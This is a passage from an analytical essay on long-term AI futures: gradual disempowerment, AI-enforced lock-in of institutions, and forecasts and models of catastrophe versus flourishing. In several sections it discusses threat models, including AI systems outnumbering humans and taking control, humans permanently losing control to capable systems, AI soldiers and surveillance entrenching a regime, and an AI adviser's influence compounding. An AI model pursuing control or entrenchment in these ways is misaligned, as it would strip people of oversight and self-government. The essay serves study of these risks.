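However, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they regard systemic risks such as growing inequality and concentration of power as the most pressing. They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. So both sides expect AI to put pressure on democracy, and they mainly disagree about whether people could lose the ability to push back.

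### Does slow change give people time?

Factory owners in early industrial Britain employed young children for long hours, and Parliament took decades to restrict this effectively. If AI spreads as slowly as steam power did, people may have time to notice harms and pass laws against them. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They say that societies slowly develop "antibodies" to new dangers such as spam and online radicalisation, and that faster cultural change leaves less time to develop them.

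However, slow losses are harder to notice. If people's influence over their government could be measured and fell by 10% a year, half of it would be gone in under seven years. With elections every four years, that leaves time for only one or two. But voters would lose about a third of their influence between elections, so they would have good reason to be alarmed. If influence fell by 2% a year, losing half would take 34 years, with about eight elections in that time. Voters would lose only about 8% between elections, and most might not notice.

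People might also notice that they are losing control and still find that caution puts their country at too great a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limited AI, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose citizens had the least power. They therefore expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the United States and China have so far competed more over developing models than over using them. That may not last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the winners of past technological revolutions were the countries that spread new technology widely through their economies. A government that believed this would want to remove the rules and habits that slow adoption.

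### What have researchers measured?

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) has a formal model of one person and an AI adviser. In each round there is a probability ε that the person does what the adviser recommends. Otherwise, they do what they would have done anyway. If T₀ gives the probabilities of what happens next when the person acts alone, and D gives them when the person follows the advice, the overall probabilities are

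(1 − ε) × T₀ + ε × D

The important feature is that ε grows when the person uses the adviser and fades when they don't, so an adviser that has some influence now can use it to gain more later. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app on 20% of trips might come to follow it on 60%. The model leaves out drivers who see the suggested turn, guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. People who use advice this way keep more control than the model implies.

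In this model the driver can recover by ignoring the app for a while. A company or a country may not be able to do the same with AI, because its competitors would overtake it in the meantime. The model covers one person and doesn't include competition, so we can use it to explain how reliance builds up, but not to tell whether a society could reverse it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It distinguishes "situational" disempowerment, which concerns a person in particular circumstances, from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two could be connected. If teams of people and AI systems expressed different values from people working alone, and also outcompeted them, a growing share of the economy's work would reflect values that people didn't hold. The study can show whether this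 difference in values appears in conversations, but not whether people are losing influence over governments or markets.

To find out whether people can keep control as AI spreads gradually, researchers would need to follow whole societies over many years. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and whether new laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which currently coordinates tests of AI agents, to give early warning when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields.

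*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* proposes a scale of human agency from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. If a society's score fell from 0.8 to 0.3 by 2050, that would be good evidence that Kulveit and colleagues were right about the direction of change, but not that the loss was permanent, because the score measures only current agency. Better evidence of permanence would be whether people failed when they tried to take decisions back from AI, such as who receives a pension or when the police may use force.

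## Can a partly good world become permanent?

Every government so far has depended on people who die, change their minds or switch sides. Much of the case for expecting intermediate worlds to end relies on this turnover continuing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could stop it by letting people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. If the goal were modest, such as keeping everyone fed and preventing war, the institution would preserve an intermediate world.

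Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Somebody would also have to learn how to make such systems reliably pursue an intended goal, which nobody can do yet. And a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues argue that all this is feasible, but say little about how likely it is.

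### How could AI make institutions last?

The American constitution doesn't record what its framers would have thought about wiretaps. An AI system could preserve much more of the thinking of an institution's founders by spending years asking them about difficult cases. Later officials could then consult it almost as if the founders were still there. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

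Copying protects such a record from accidents. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance of losing most of them in the same year is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. As with the hard drives in Eubanks's example, the calculation fails if one disaster can destroy every copy. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies across the Earth and eventually other planets.

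An exact record is little use if the goals of the AI systems running the institution gradually change. For important or unfamiliar decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original AI, which has had no chance to change, and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and have them debate the answer. It could also periodically reset the systems that do routine work to a tested state.

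Coups tend to succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside, and AI soldiers that all shared the institution's goal would do neither. AI would also make surveillance cheap, and the institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival of similar strength or escaping into space. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years because other countries defeated it, but an institution that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies on Earth.

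Ending ageing might prolong dictatorships less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Evidently most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing. An AI ruler with backups would be harder to remove than an ageless human one.

MacAskill adds that people could choose their successors' values. A dictatorship could create citizens who sincerely approved of it, and then it wouldn't need a secret police. A democracy, with better intentions, might design AIs and children who could never doubt the moral beliefs of the day. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations seeing things afresh. If it does, designing successors this way would end moral progress.

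A permanent arrangement wouldn't need a single ruler. If defence stayed much easier than attack even once technology stopped advancing, nobody could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and several powers could survive indefinitely. MacAskill thinks the distances between stars might have this effect, so whoever first settled a star system could keep it. Countries could also sign treaties enforced by AI systems, if each could check that the others' AI soldiers and police were loyal to the treaty.

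A government also wouldn't need all this technology on the first day. If it was secure for ten years, it could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

For a government to become permanent, its risk of falling has to shrink fast enough from one term to the next, as with Bostrom's cycles of collapse. Longer terms alone aren't enough. If each term were twice as long as the last but carried the same risk, the government would still fall eventually.

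### How could a comfortable world fall far short?

MacAskill's essay belongs to his series *Better Futures* (2025), which separates the chance that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly everything from how good the future is if it does. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) deals with the second question. Its standard is the "best feasible future", which only one future in 10,000 would beat. A "near-best" future has at least 90% of that future's value, and a "mostly great" one at least 50%.

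Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nobody fights wars, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably call this world mostly great. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that this world, or one much like it, could still have a flaw that deprives it of most of its potential value.

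For example, people might own billions of conscious AI systems and use them as they liked. If they gave those systems full voting rights instead, the AIs could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a terrible mistake if human values had special importance. Or people might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. The inhabitants might not notice anything wrong. Past societies often failed to see that slavery or the subjugation of women was wrong, and sometimes even the victims didn't see it.

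Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, not a sum. Take a world that scores 0.9 out of 1 for freedom, happiness, diversity and its use of space, but 0.2 for its treatment of digital minds. The average score is 0.76, but the product is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

The world does well on most counts but gets 13% of the maximum because of one failure. A world that scored 0.9 on all five counts would get only 59%.

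If each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the average future has a value of about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, while one in a thousand exceeds 0.48. If 0.48 counts as the best feasible value, under 2% of futures would be mostly great.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Each extra factor halves the average, and there is no agreed way to count factors. The factors probably aren't independent either, since a society that cared about freedom might also be kinder to digital minds. If all five always had the same score, the average would be 0.17 and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model also leaves out futures of negative value, which seem easy to produce. Including them could lower the average further. The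 model explains how a pleasant world could be far from the best, but it doesn't show how many futures are like that.

### What happens to the forecast?

Daniel's model does not include a permanent middling world. Nadia agrees with him that a middling world has a 1% chance each year of ending in catastrophe and a 2% chance of ending in secure flourishing, but she adds a 1% chance each year that somebody makes it permanent. Her forecast, starting from the end of 2026, is as follows.

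| State of the world | End of 2035 | End of 2050 | End of 2100 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, still open | 70% | 38% | 5% | 0% |
| Middle, permanent | 8% | 15% | 24% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 8% | 15% | 24% | 25% |
| Flourishing | 15% | 31% | 47% | 50% |

An observer might be unable to tell the two kinds of intermediate world apart. Nadia gives them a combined 77% in 2035, almost the same as Daniel's 76%. For 2100, Nadia's total is 29%, compared with Daniel's 11%, and about four fifths of that 29% is for intermediate worlds that will never end.

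Like Daniel, Finnveden and colleagues reason that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. But Daniel assumes that every stable state is either a catastrophe or secure flourishing, while Nadia allows a third kind (Bostrom's plateau would be an example).

Nadia's 1% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate to replace it. MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. This suggests much would remain unsettled in 2100, whereas Nadia thinks the world will almost certainly have reached an endpoint by then. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Lock-in could still be quite unlikely, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction by 2100 a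 1% chance.

### Is a permanent middling world a catastrophe?

Nadia can report her beliefs about 2100 in at least three ways.

| How she counts the permanent middle | Catastrophe | Middle | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the middle, going by how life looks in 2100 | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| As existential catastrophe, because its potential is lost | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| As flourishing, because people live well and securely | 24% | 5% | 71% |

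Her probability of catastrophe doubles between the first row and the second, although she expects the same events. Someone who read only the headline might think she had become much more worried about AI.

The second row follows from definitions based on lost potential. *What is lock-in* explains that Toby Ord counts a "desired dystopia" as an existential catastrophe. The inhabitants of such a world want it, but they are misguided and could have achieved far more. The third row would appeal to someone who thinks a secure common-sense utopia is good enough.

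A simple model in *The case for trying to make good futures better* has an even larger gap. It gives extinction a 10% chance, and a near-best future a 10% chance if humanity survives. All other futures in which humanity survives are only 1% as good as that, and together they have an 81% chance. If those futures are pleasant and permanent, the chance that things go badly is 10% counting only extinction and 91% counting lost potential as well.

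A world with 1% of the possible value needn't be barren or hollow. According to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, even our own world without its harm and pain might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future.

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe requires a drastic loss but doesn't set a percentage. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives an example of a loss that clearly isn't drastic. A strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian rule makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. The expected loss from the government is about five times that from the terrorists, yet the government isn't an existential catastrophe. If the future would otherwise have been the best feasible one, the future under this government would still count as near-best.

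For larger losses, the probability of existential catastrophe depends heavily on how large a loss counts as "drastic". In the model with five independent factors, 38% of futures lose more than 99% of the best feasible value, 81% lose more than 90%, and 98% lose more than half.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that most kinds of lock-in that move the world away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. If that is correct, few permanent worlds are middling in value, even if life in many of them seems middling.

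A good reply from MacAskill and Assadi is that different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that use their resources very well hold 40% of all resources and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 40% of its possible value. Another reader noted that with vast numbers of groups, their differences would tend to average out and most futures would have similar total value. A mediocre total might then be very hard to avoid.

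### Would the lock hold?

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that an institution could preserve information and, once dominant, fight off disruption. They are less sure that it could keep its AI systems loyal. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience can change, and an AI's values might be spread out in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every possible source of value drift.

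A reader of *Against Maxipok* argued that even an AI with fixed values would keep learning, and that new evidence could change what its concepts meant. For example, an AI might be told to protect every person, and then somebody invents minds that can merge and split. Restarting the original AI and asking it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because somebody would have to describe the new minds to it, and the description could influence its answer.

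Comparing several copies helps catch random mistakes, but copies that share a flaw may all agree on the wrong answer. The institution could ban dangerous questions, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether. It might then be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, but it could still last hundreds of millions of years.

The same reader pointed out that rational agents sometimes have reasons to act at random, so an AI dictator might one day leave people a way out by chance. If the chance were one in a million each year, the average wait would be a million years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a powerful alien civilisation might end the arrangement, and that usable energy will eventually run out.

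An institution is much easier to defeat before it becomes dominant, so rivals who saw someone preparing to make the world's laws permanent would have an obvious reason to attack. Getting most of the great powers to agree may be the hardest condition to meet.

The future may not stay open even if nobody learns how to give AI lasting goals. Finnveden and colleagues warn that people might keep building more capable systems and permanently lose control to them. Some of the futures Nadia counts as a permanent middle would then be catastrophes instead.

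### Could AI lead people to better values?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that great futures are rare applies only to futures in which no more people than today seriously try to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. Wise AI advisers might persuade many more people to try, and people who were going to make a mediocre world permanent might reconsider.

MacAskill and Assadi consider the argument that once people are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could determine how they spend the rest. But people might be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine them spending their fortunes on endless temples to a favourite god. An immortal dictator might understand what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being convinced.

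One reader of *Against Maxipok* was more hopeful about people who want to do what is right but are unsure what that is. If they shared all their evidence, their moral beliefs should move closer together. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for people with fixed aims. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing evidence won't settle their dispute.

People could also make openness permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every change except those that come from an approved process, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The institution could last for a million years while the society under it kept improving. This lock-in would be unusual because it would preserve the institution without preserving the middling quality of life. People would have to set up the institution before a less open one took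 control.

### How much better could the best future be?

Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by the gambles people should accept. On this definition, if a permanent common-sense utopia has 1% of the value of the best feasible future, we should give it up for a gamble with a 2% chance of that future and a 98% chance of extinction. Most people would find this monstrous. MacAskill and Assadi admit that their own intuitions favour the guaranteed utopia over a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

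People who accept such gambles usually think that twice as many resources, used equally well, make a future twice as good. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the possible value. A common-sense utopia in one solar system would have far less, and making it permanent would be almost as bad as extinction.

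On the alternative view, goodness has a ceiling, and a common-sense utopia already comes close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views of this kind still make great futures rare. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range each extra bit of good counts about as much as the last. If the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution, and we add up the good and the bad separately, even a small proportion of bad can keep a huge civilisation from being mostly great.

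They find that great futures are easy to reach on only a narrow group of views, and they think those views have serious problems. But they leave out moral views on which some futures can't be compared with each other. On those views, a world may not have a definite percentage of the possible value. A person could also be more confident that a common-sense utopia is worth keeping than that any theory about the ceiling on value is correct. She would then count a secure common-sense utopia as flourishing, while still worrying about permanent worlds with poverty, tyranny or mistreated digital minds.

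## Do intermediate worlds end well or badly?

Daniel expects one in three intermediate worlds to end in catastrophe. He puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and the yearly chance of secure flourishing at 2%, and he assumes that neither ever changes.

Suppose instead that people slowly get better at avoiding disaster, so the catastrophe rate halves every 20 years while the flourishing rate stays at 2%. Then about 16% of worlds end in catastrophe. Three quarters of those catastrophes happen by the end of 2050, and a world still intermediate on that date has only about an 8% chance of ending badly. The table compares this with other invented cases, all starting at the end of 2026.

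| How the yearly rates change | Worlds that end in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe stays at 1%, flourishing at 2% | 33% |
| Catastrophe halves every 20 years | 16% |
| Flourishing halves every 20 years | 65% |
| Flourishing is impossible for 30 years, then 2% | 51% |

The first three cases start with identical rates, so we couldn't tell them apart even with an accurate estimate of today's danger. The last may be the most realistic, because secure flourishing probably requires things that take decades to build, such as treaties that rival powers trust, while a catastrophe might need only one bad failure.

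The order of inventions could matter too. Bostrom suggests that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology can provide, but that the results may depend on which technologies come first, on laws and customs, and on chance. A world that learns to stop new diseases before it learns to design them has better prospects than one that learns these in the opposite order, even if both end up with the same knowledge.

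### Is this a time of perils?

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and soon becomes able to destroy itself. Some species learn to limit what they have made and get through this "time of perils", and the others die. Toby Ord takes a similar view of humanity in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but hopes that humanity can reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low. He compares humanity to a young person who may yet develop patience, prudence and other virtues.

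The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that this hope requires the risk to fall soon and steeply. In his model, each century of the perils has a 20% risk of extinction, and each later century has a much smaller one. He then calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The table's last three columns give his results in centuries of human life as valuable as the present one. The second column follows from his assumptions.

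| Length of the perils | Chance of getting through | Value if later risk is 1% a century | Value if 0.1% | Value if 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The longer the perils last, the fewer worlds get through them. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with one who faces the same daily odds for a year. The first has a fair chance of a long life, and the second has practically none. How long a world survives after the perils depends on the risk that remains. At 1% a century, it would last about 10,000 years on average, and at 0.01%, about a million.

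Thorstad doubts that the usual reasons for optimism could reduce risk 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%. International unity would give decision-makers more reason to care about everyone's survival, but a government that answers to 5% of the world's people would answer to only 20 times as many if it governed everyone. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each already have over 15% of the world's people. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 a century. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth.

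These are good objections to relying on wisdom or space travel. But Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI could end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. That is a reasonable limit for a short paper, but it leaves out what may be the fastest way for an intermediate AI world to end well.

### Could the danger fall that far?

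*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as the condition that causes it, so nuclear war remains a risk for as long as people live with nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from a change, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and may disappear once the change is over. If superintelligence is impossible, it poses no danger however long people wait. The post concludes that it would be reasonable to put the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. Asked why not 0.5%, the author called it a subjective judgement, but said that 0.5% felt too low and that more than 10% might be right.

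The weak point is that some danger could remain after the transition, as the post acknowledges, unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. If several powers each had a superintelligence, they might survive its arrival and then spend centuries at risk of war, so the transition risk would have become a state risk.

Readers of Thorstad's 2022 forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* debated what to expect of existential risk without considering any particular technology. One argued that humanity has survived long enough to show that the risk used to be low. If it is high now, it must either stay high or fall, and the reader saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high. Another replied that risk might also oscillate or wander, and that it made little sense to discuss a danger created by technology without looking at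 the technology. The first reader admitted overlooking oscillation.

A reader also noted that even a risk of 0.01% a century would leave almost no chance of surviving ten billion years. Thorstad replied that, in most models, lasting survival requires the risk to keep falling exponentially or faster. The finite-sum condition is a little easier to meet. If the risk were 1% in the first century, a quarter of 1% in the second, a ninth of 1% in the third and so on, it would fall more slowly than exponentially, but the total over all time would still be under 2%.

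The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has a different reply. He argues that the time of perils view needn't be likely, because even a 1% chance that humanity is about to reach lasting safety would make preventing extinction enormously valuable. Thorstad responded in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He says the strong version of the view claims that the risk is 10–20% this century, that it will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He thinks anyone who gives this combination a 1% chance should argue for that figure. Chappell answered in the comments that he used his numbers only to illustrate how expected value works.

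Chappell's logic is sound, but it doesn't help with a forecast. Someone who thought there was only a 1% chance of the danger ever ending would expect nearly every intermediate world to end in catastrophe, but she could still have an excellent reason to spend her career trying to prevent it.

### Does it help to wait?

One view is that a longer intermediate period gives alignment researchers time to solve their problem and governments time to build institutions that can cope. Another is that every extra year exposes the world to war, pandemics and the misuse of AI, while people gradually lose influence. Either could be right, depending on whether each year of delay reduces the danger of the transition by more than the danger it adds.

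Suppose that building superintelligence today has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of preparation reduces that chance by 3% of its current value. Suppose also that each year of waiting has its own risk of catastrophe, either 0.1% or 1%. These figures are again invented.

| Years of delay | Risk when superintelligence arrives | Total risk if waiting costs 0.1% a year | Total risk if waiting costs 1% a year |
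|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 11% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 3% | 9% | 47% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 18% | 87% |

If waiting carries a risk of 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 60 years, but at 1% a year even a short delay does harm. Roughly, another year of delay helps if it reduces the risk of the transition by more than the risk it adds. A permanent delay never works in this example, because the yearly risk of waiting stays constant.

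The case for waiting also depends on what people do with the time. The 3% improvement might come from experiments on ever more capable AI systems, and if so, a ban on building them would stop the improvement too. A world could also pass the point of no return during a delay meant to keep it safe. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's 2002 warning that humanity's core values might erode over a long period, but that choices made early on could settle the outcome.

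Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more general case for speed. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, and technology passes through each level once. Moving faster means spending less time at every dangerous level. If the world took 40 years to get through a stretch with a 0.5% yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 18%, but at double the speed it would be under 10%. Going back to the technology of 1924 might lower the yearly risk, but the world would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

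Their conclusion changes if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. If each new technology carries a one-time risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, the speed of invention doesn't affect the total risk. The only way to reduce the total risk is to leave some technologies uninvented.

They also give an example in which faster growth leads to catastrophe. Suppose safety improves with calendar time, whatever happens to technology, so that the risk from a given level of technology is inversely proportional to the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows more slowly than linearly, the total risk is finite and the world may survive forever. If it grows faster than linearly, catastrophe is certain. People who want to delay AI arguably hold a similar view, since they expect laws, treaties and alignment research to improve even while AI stands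 still.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results are about speeding up all technology equally. They accept that it may be better to speed up vaccines and slow down tools for engineering diseases than to treat all technology alike. So a person could agree with their model and still want to delay only AI. In the abstract of a newer version, from December 2025, they write that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". That is an argument against stagnation, but growth could still be too fast.

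They suggest that the danger might fall as people become richer. Extra consumption then matters less to people and they have more to lose, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and later fall, as pollution did in some countries as they grew richer. Thorstad objects that safety is a global public good, which each country would like others to pay for, and that safety technologies can themselves be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

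*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if people fix an AI system's values before they realise that growth is making extinction more likely, the system may underestimate the risk and never pay for protection. Wealth would then come too late to help. The argument from wealth therefore depends on people still being in charge, and able to cooperate, when they become rich enough to want more safety.

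### Could the middle be a good place to stop for a while?

Some people think humanity should aim for an intermediate world. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then work out what kind of future would be best, and only then try to bring it about. The second stage, the "long reflection", might last for centuries, and people would avoid steps they couldn't undo while it lasted.

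MacAskill's "viatopia" is a similar idea with fewer details. It is a society on course for a near-best future, even if nobody in it knows yet what that future is. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with different moral views could thrive, and the society would make big decisions carefully and keep many options open. Unlike a utopia, a viatopia is mainly valuable for where it leads. It needn't involve a pause, since trade, science and ordinary politics could continue.

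Both proposals try to make the rate of good endings much higher than the rate of bad ones. They are attractive because presumably nobody knows what the best future is. But the stage has to last long enough to serve its purpose. If a reflection takes a thousand years and has a 0.1% yearly chance of ending in catastrophe, it has a 63% chance of failing before it finishes. At 0.01% a year, the chance of failure is still almost 10%. The long reflection therefore can't replace existential security, which is why Ord puts security first.

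The reflection also has to be protected from people who don't want to wait. Suppose most of the world agrees to postpone settling other star systems until philosophers and voters have thought about it for longer. One country could end the reflection early by launching its probes anyway, and it might gain territory that nobody could take back. To prevent this, the others would need the power to stop any launch, but a government with that much power might never give it up, and the reflection could turn into a permanent middling world. Viatopia is more flexible because it doesn't require everyone to wait, but it faces the same problem whenever somebody can gain by making an irreversible choice first.

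### Can good values survive competition?

Joe Carlsmith considers a broader version of this problem in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive once technology is advanced enough. People could still have AI systems compete on their behalf, as parents can hire a guard to protect their children. His main question is whether good values would remain competitive even if everyone could use AI to pursue whatever they wanted.

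Carlsmith separates two dangers. One is the kind found in an arms race, where all sides waste money on weapons and would prefer a deal to spend less. He is fairly hopeful about this kind, because everyone gains from cooperating, and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

The problem is harder if some values have a built-in advantage. The usual reason for optimism is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which Carlsmith credits to Paul Christiano: people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power, then use that power for better purposes. But Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who copied it would destroy what they were competing for, and they couldn't bargain with it to stop, because it likes burning galaxies.

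Some of his other examples could apply much sooner. A country that refuses to lie, has to protect fragile human bodies, or stops to think about whether its plans are cruel may lose to one that doesn't. If so, a balance among several powers could get worse over time even with perfectly obedient AI. A longer intermediate period would then make a good ending less likely.

The obvious remedy is to stop such values from gaining power, but this might require frightening control over what people may create or become. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of that control. He isn't certain that unrestrained competition would be worthless, since locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. Much also depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One reader thought defence was about 80% likely to be easier and estimated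 that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Nobody has evidence about wars between galaxies, so these figures show only that the worry can be serious without being overwhelming.

### Which way do forecasters expect it to go?

Some of the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 cover good and bad outcomes as well as intermediate ones, so we can calculate whether worlds that leave the middle are more likely to end well or badly. The table uses the July 2025 Metaculus figures for Aaronson and Barak's five worlds and the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2023 project with sceptics and people concerned about AI risk.

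| Forecast | Middle | Bad outcome | Very good outcome | Bad share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, for 2050 | 64% | 17% | 20% | 46% |
| Sceptics, for 2100 | 56% | 8% | 14% | 36% |
| Concerned group, for 2100 | 26% | 24% | 38% | 38% |

The sceptics and the concerned group differ by 30 percentage points on the probability of an intermediate world, but they almost agree on the ratio of bad to very good outcomes. If we take these forecasts at face value, the two groups disagree much more about how quickly the world will change than about whether it will change for better or worse.

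This agreement is fragile, because the sceptics mainly feared very low well-being and the concerned group mainly feared extinction. If we count only extinction as bad, the bad share is 0.4% for the sceptics and 29% for the concerned group. The good outcomes may not be secure. The figures also cover only worlds that leave the middle before the date, so we can't infer from them what the forecasters expect for worlds still there.

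Ord's *The Precipice* comes closer to answering that, although it covers all existential risks and not just AI. Besides the one-in-six chance of catastrophe by 2100, he gives about even odds that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. So a world that reaches 2100 without a catastrophe has about a 60% chance of eventually doing very well. On his estimates, failure is twice as likely to come after 2100 as before it. If every failure were a catastrophe and the risk stayed at one in six a century, the time of perils would last a little under four centuries.
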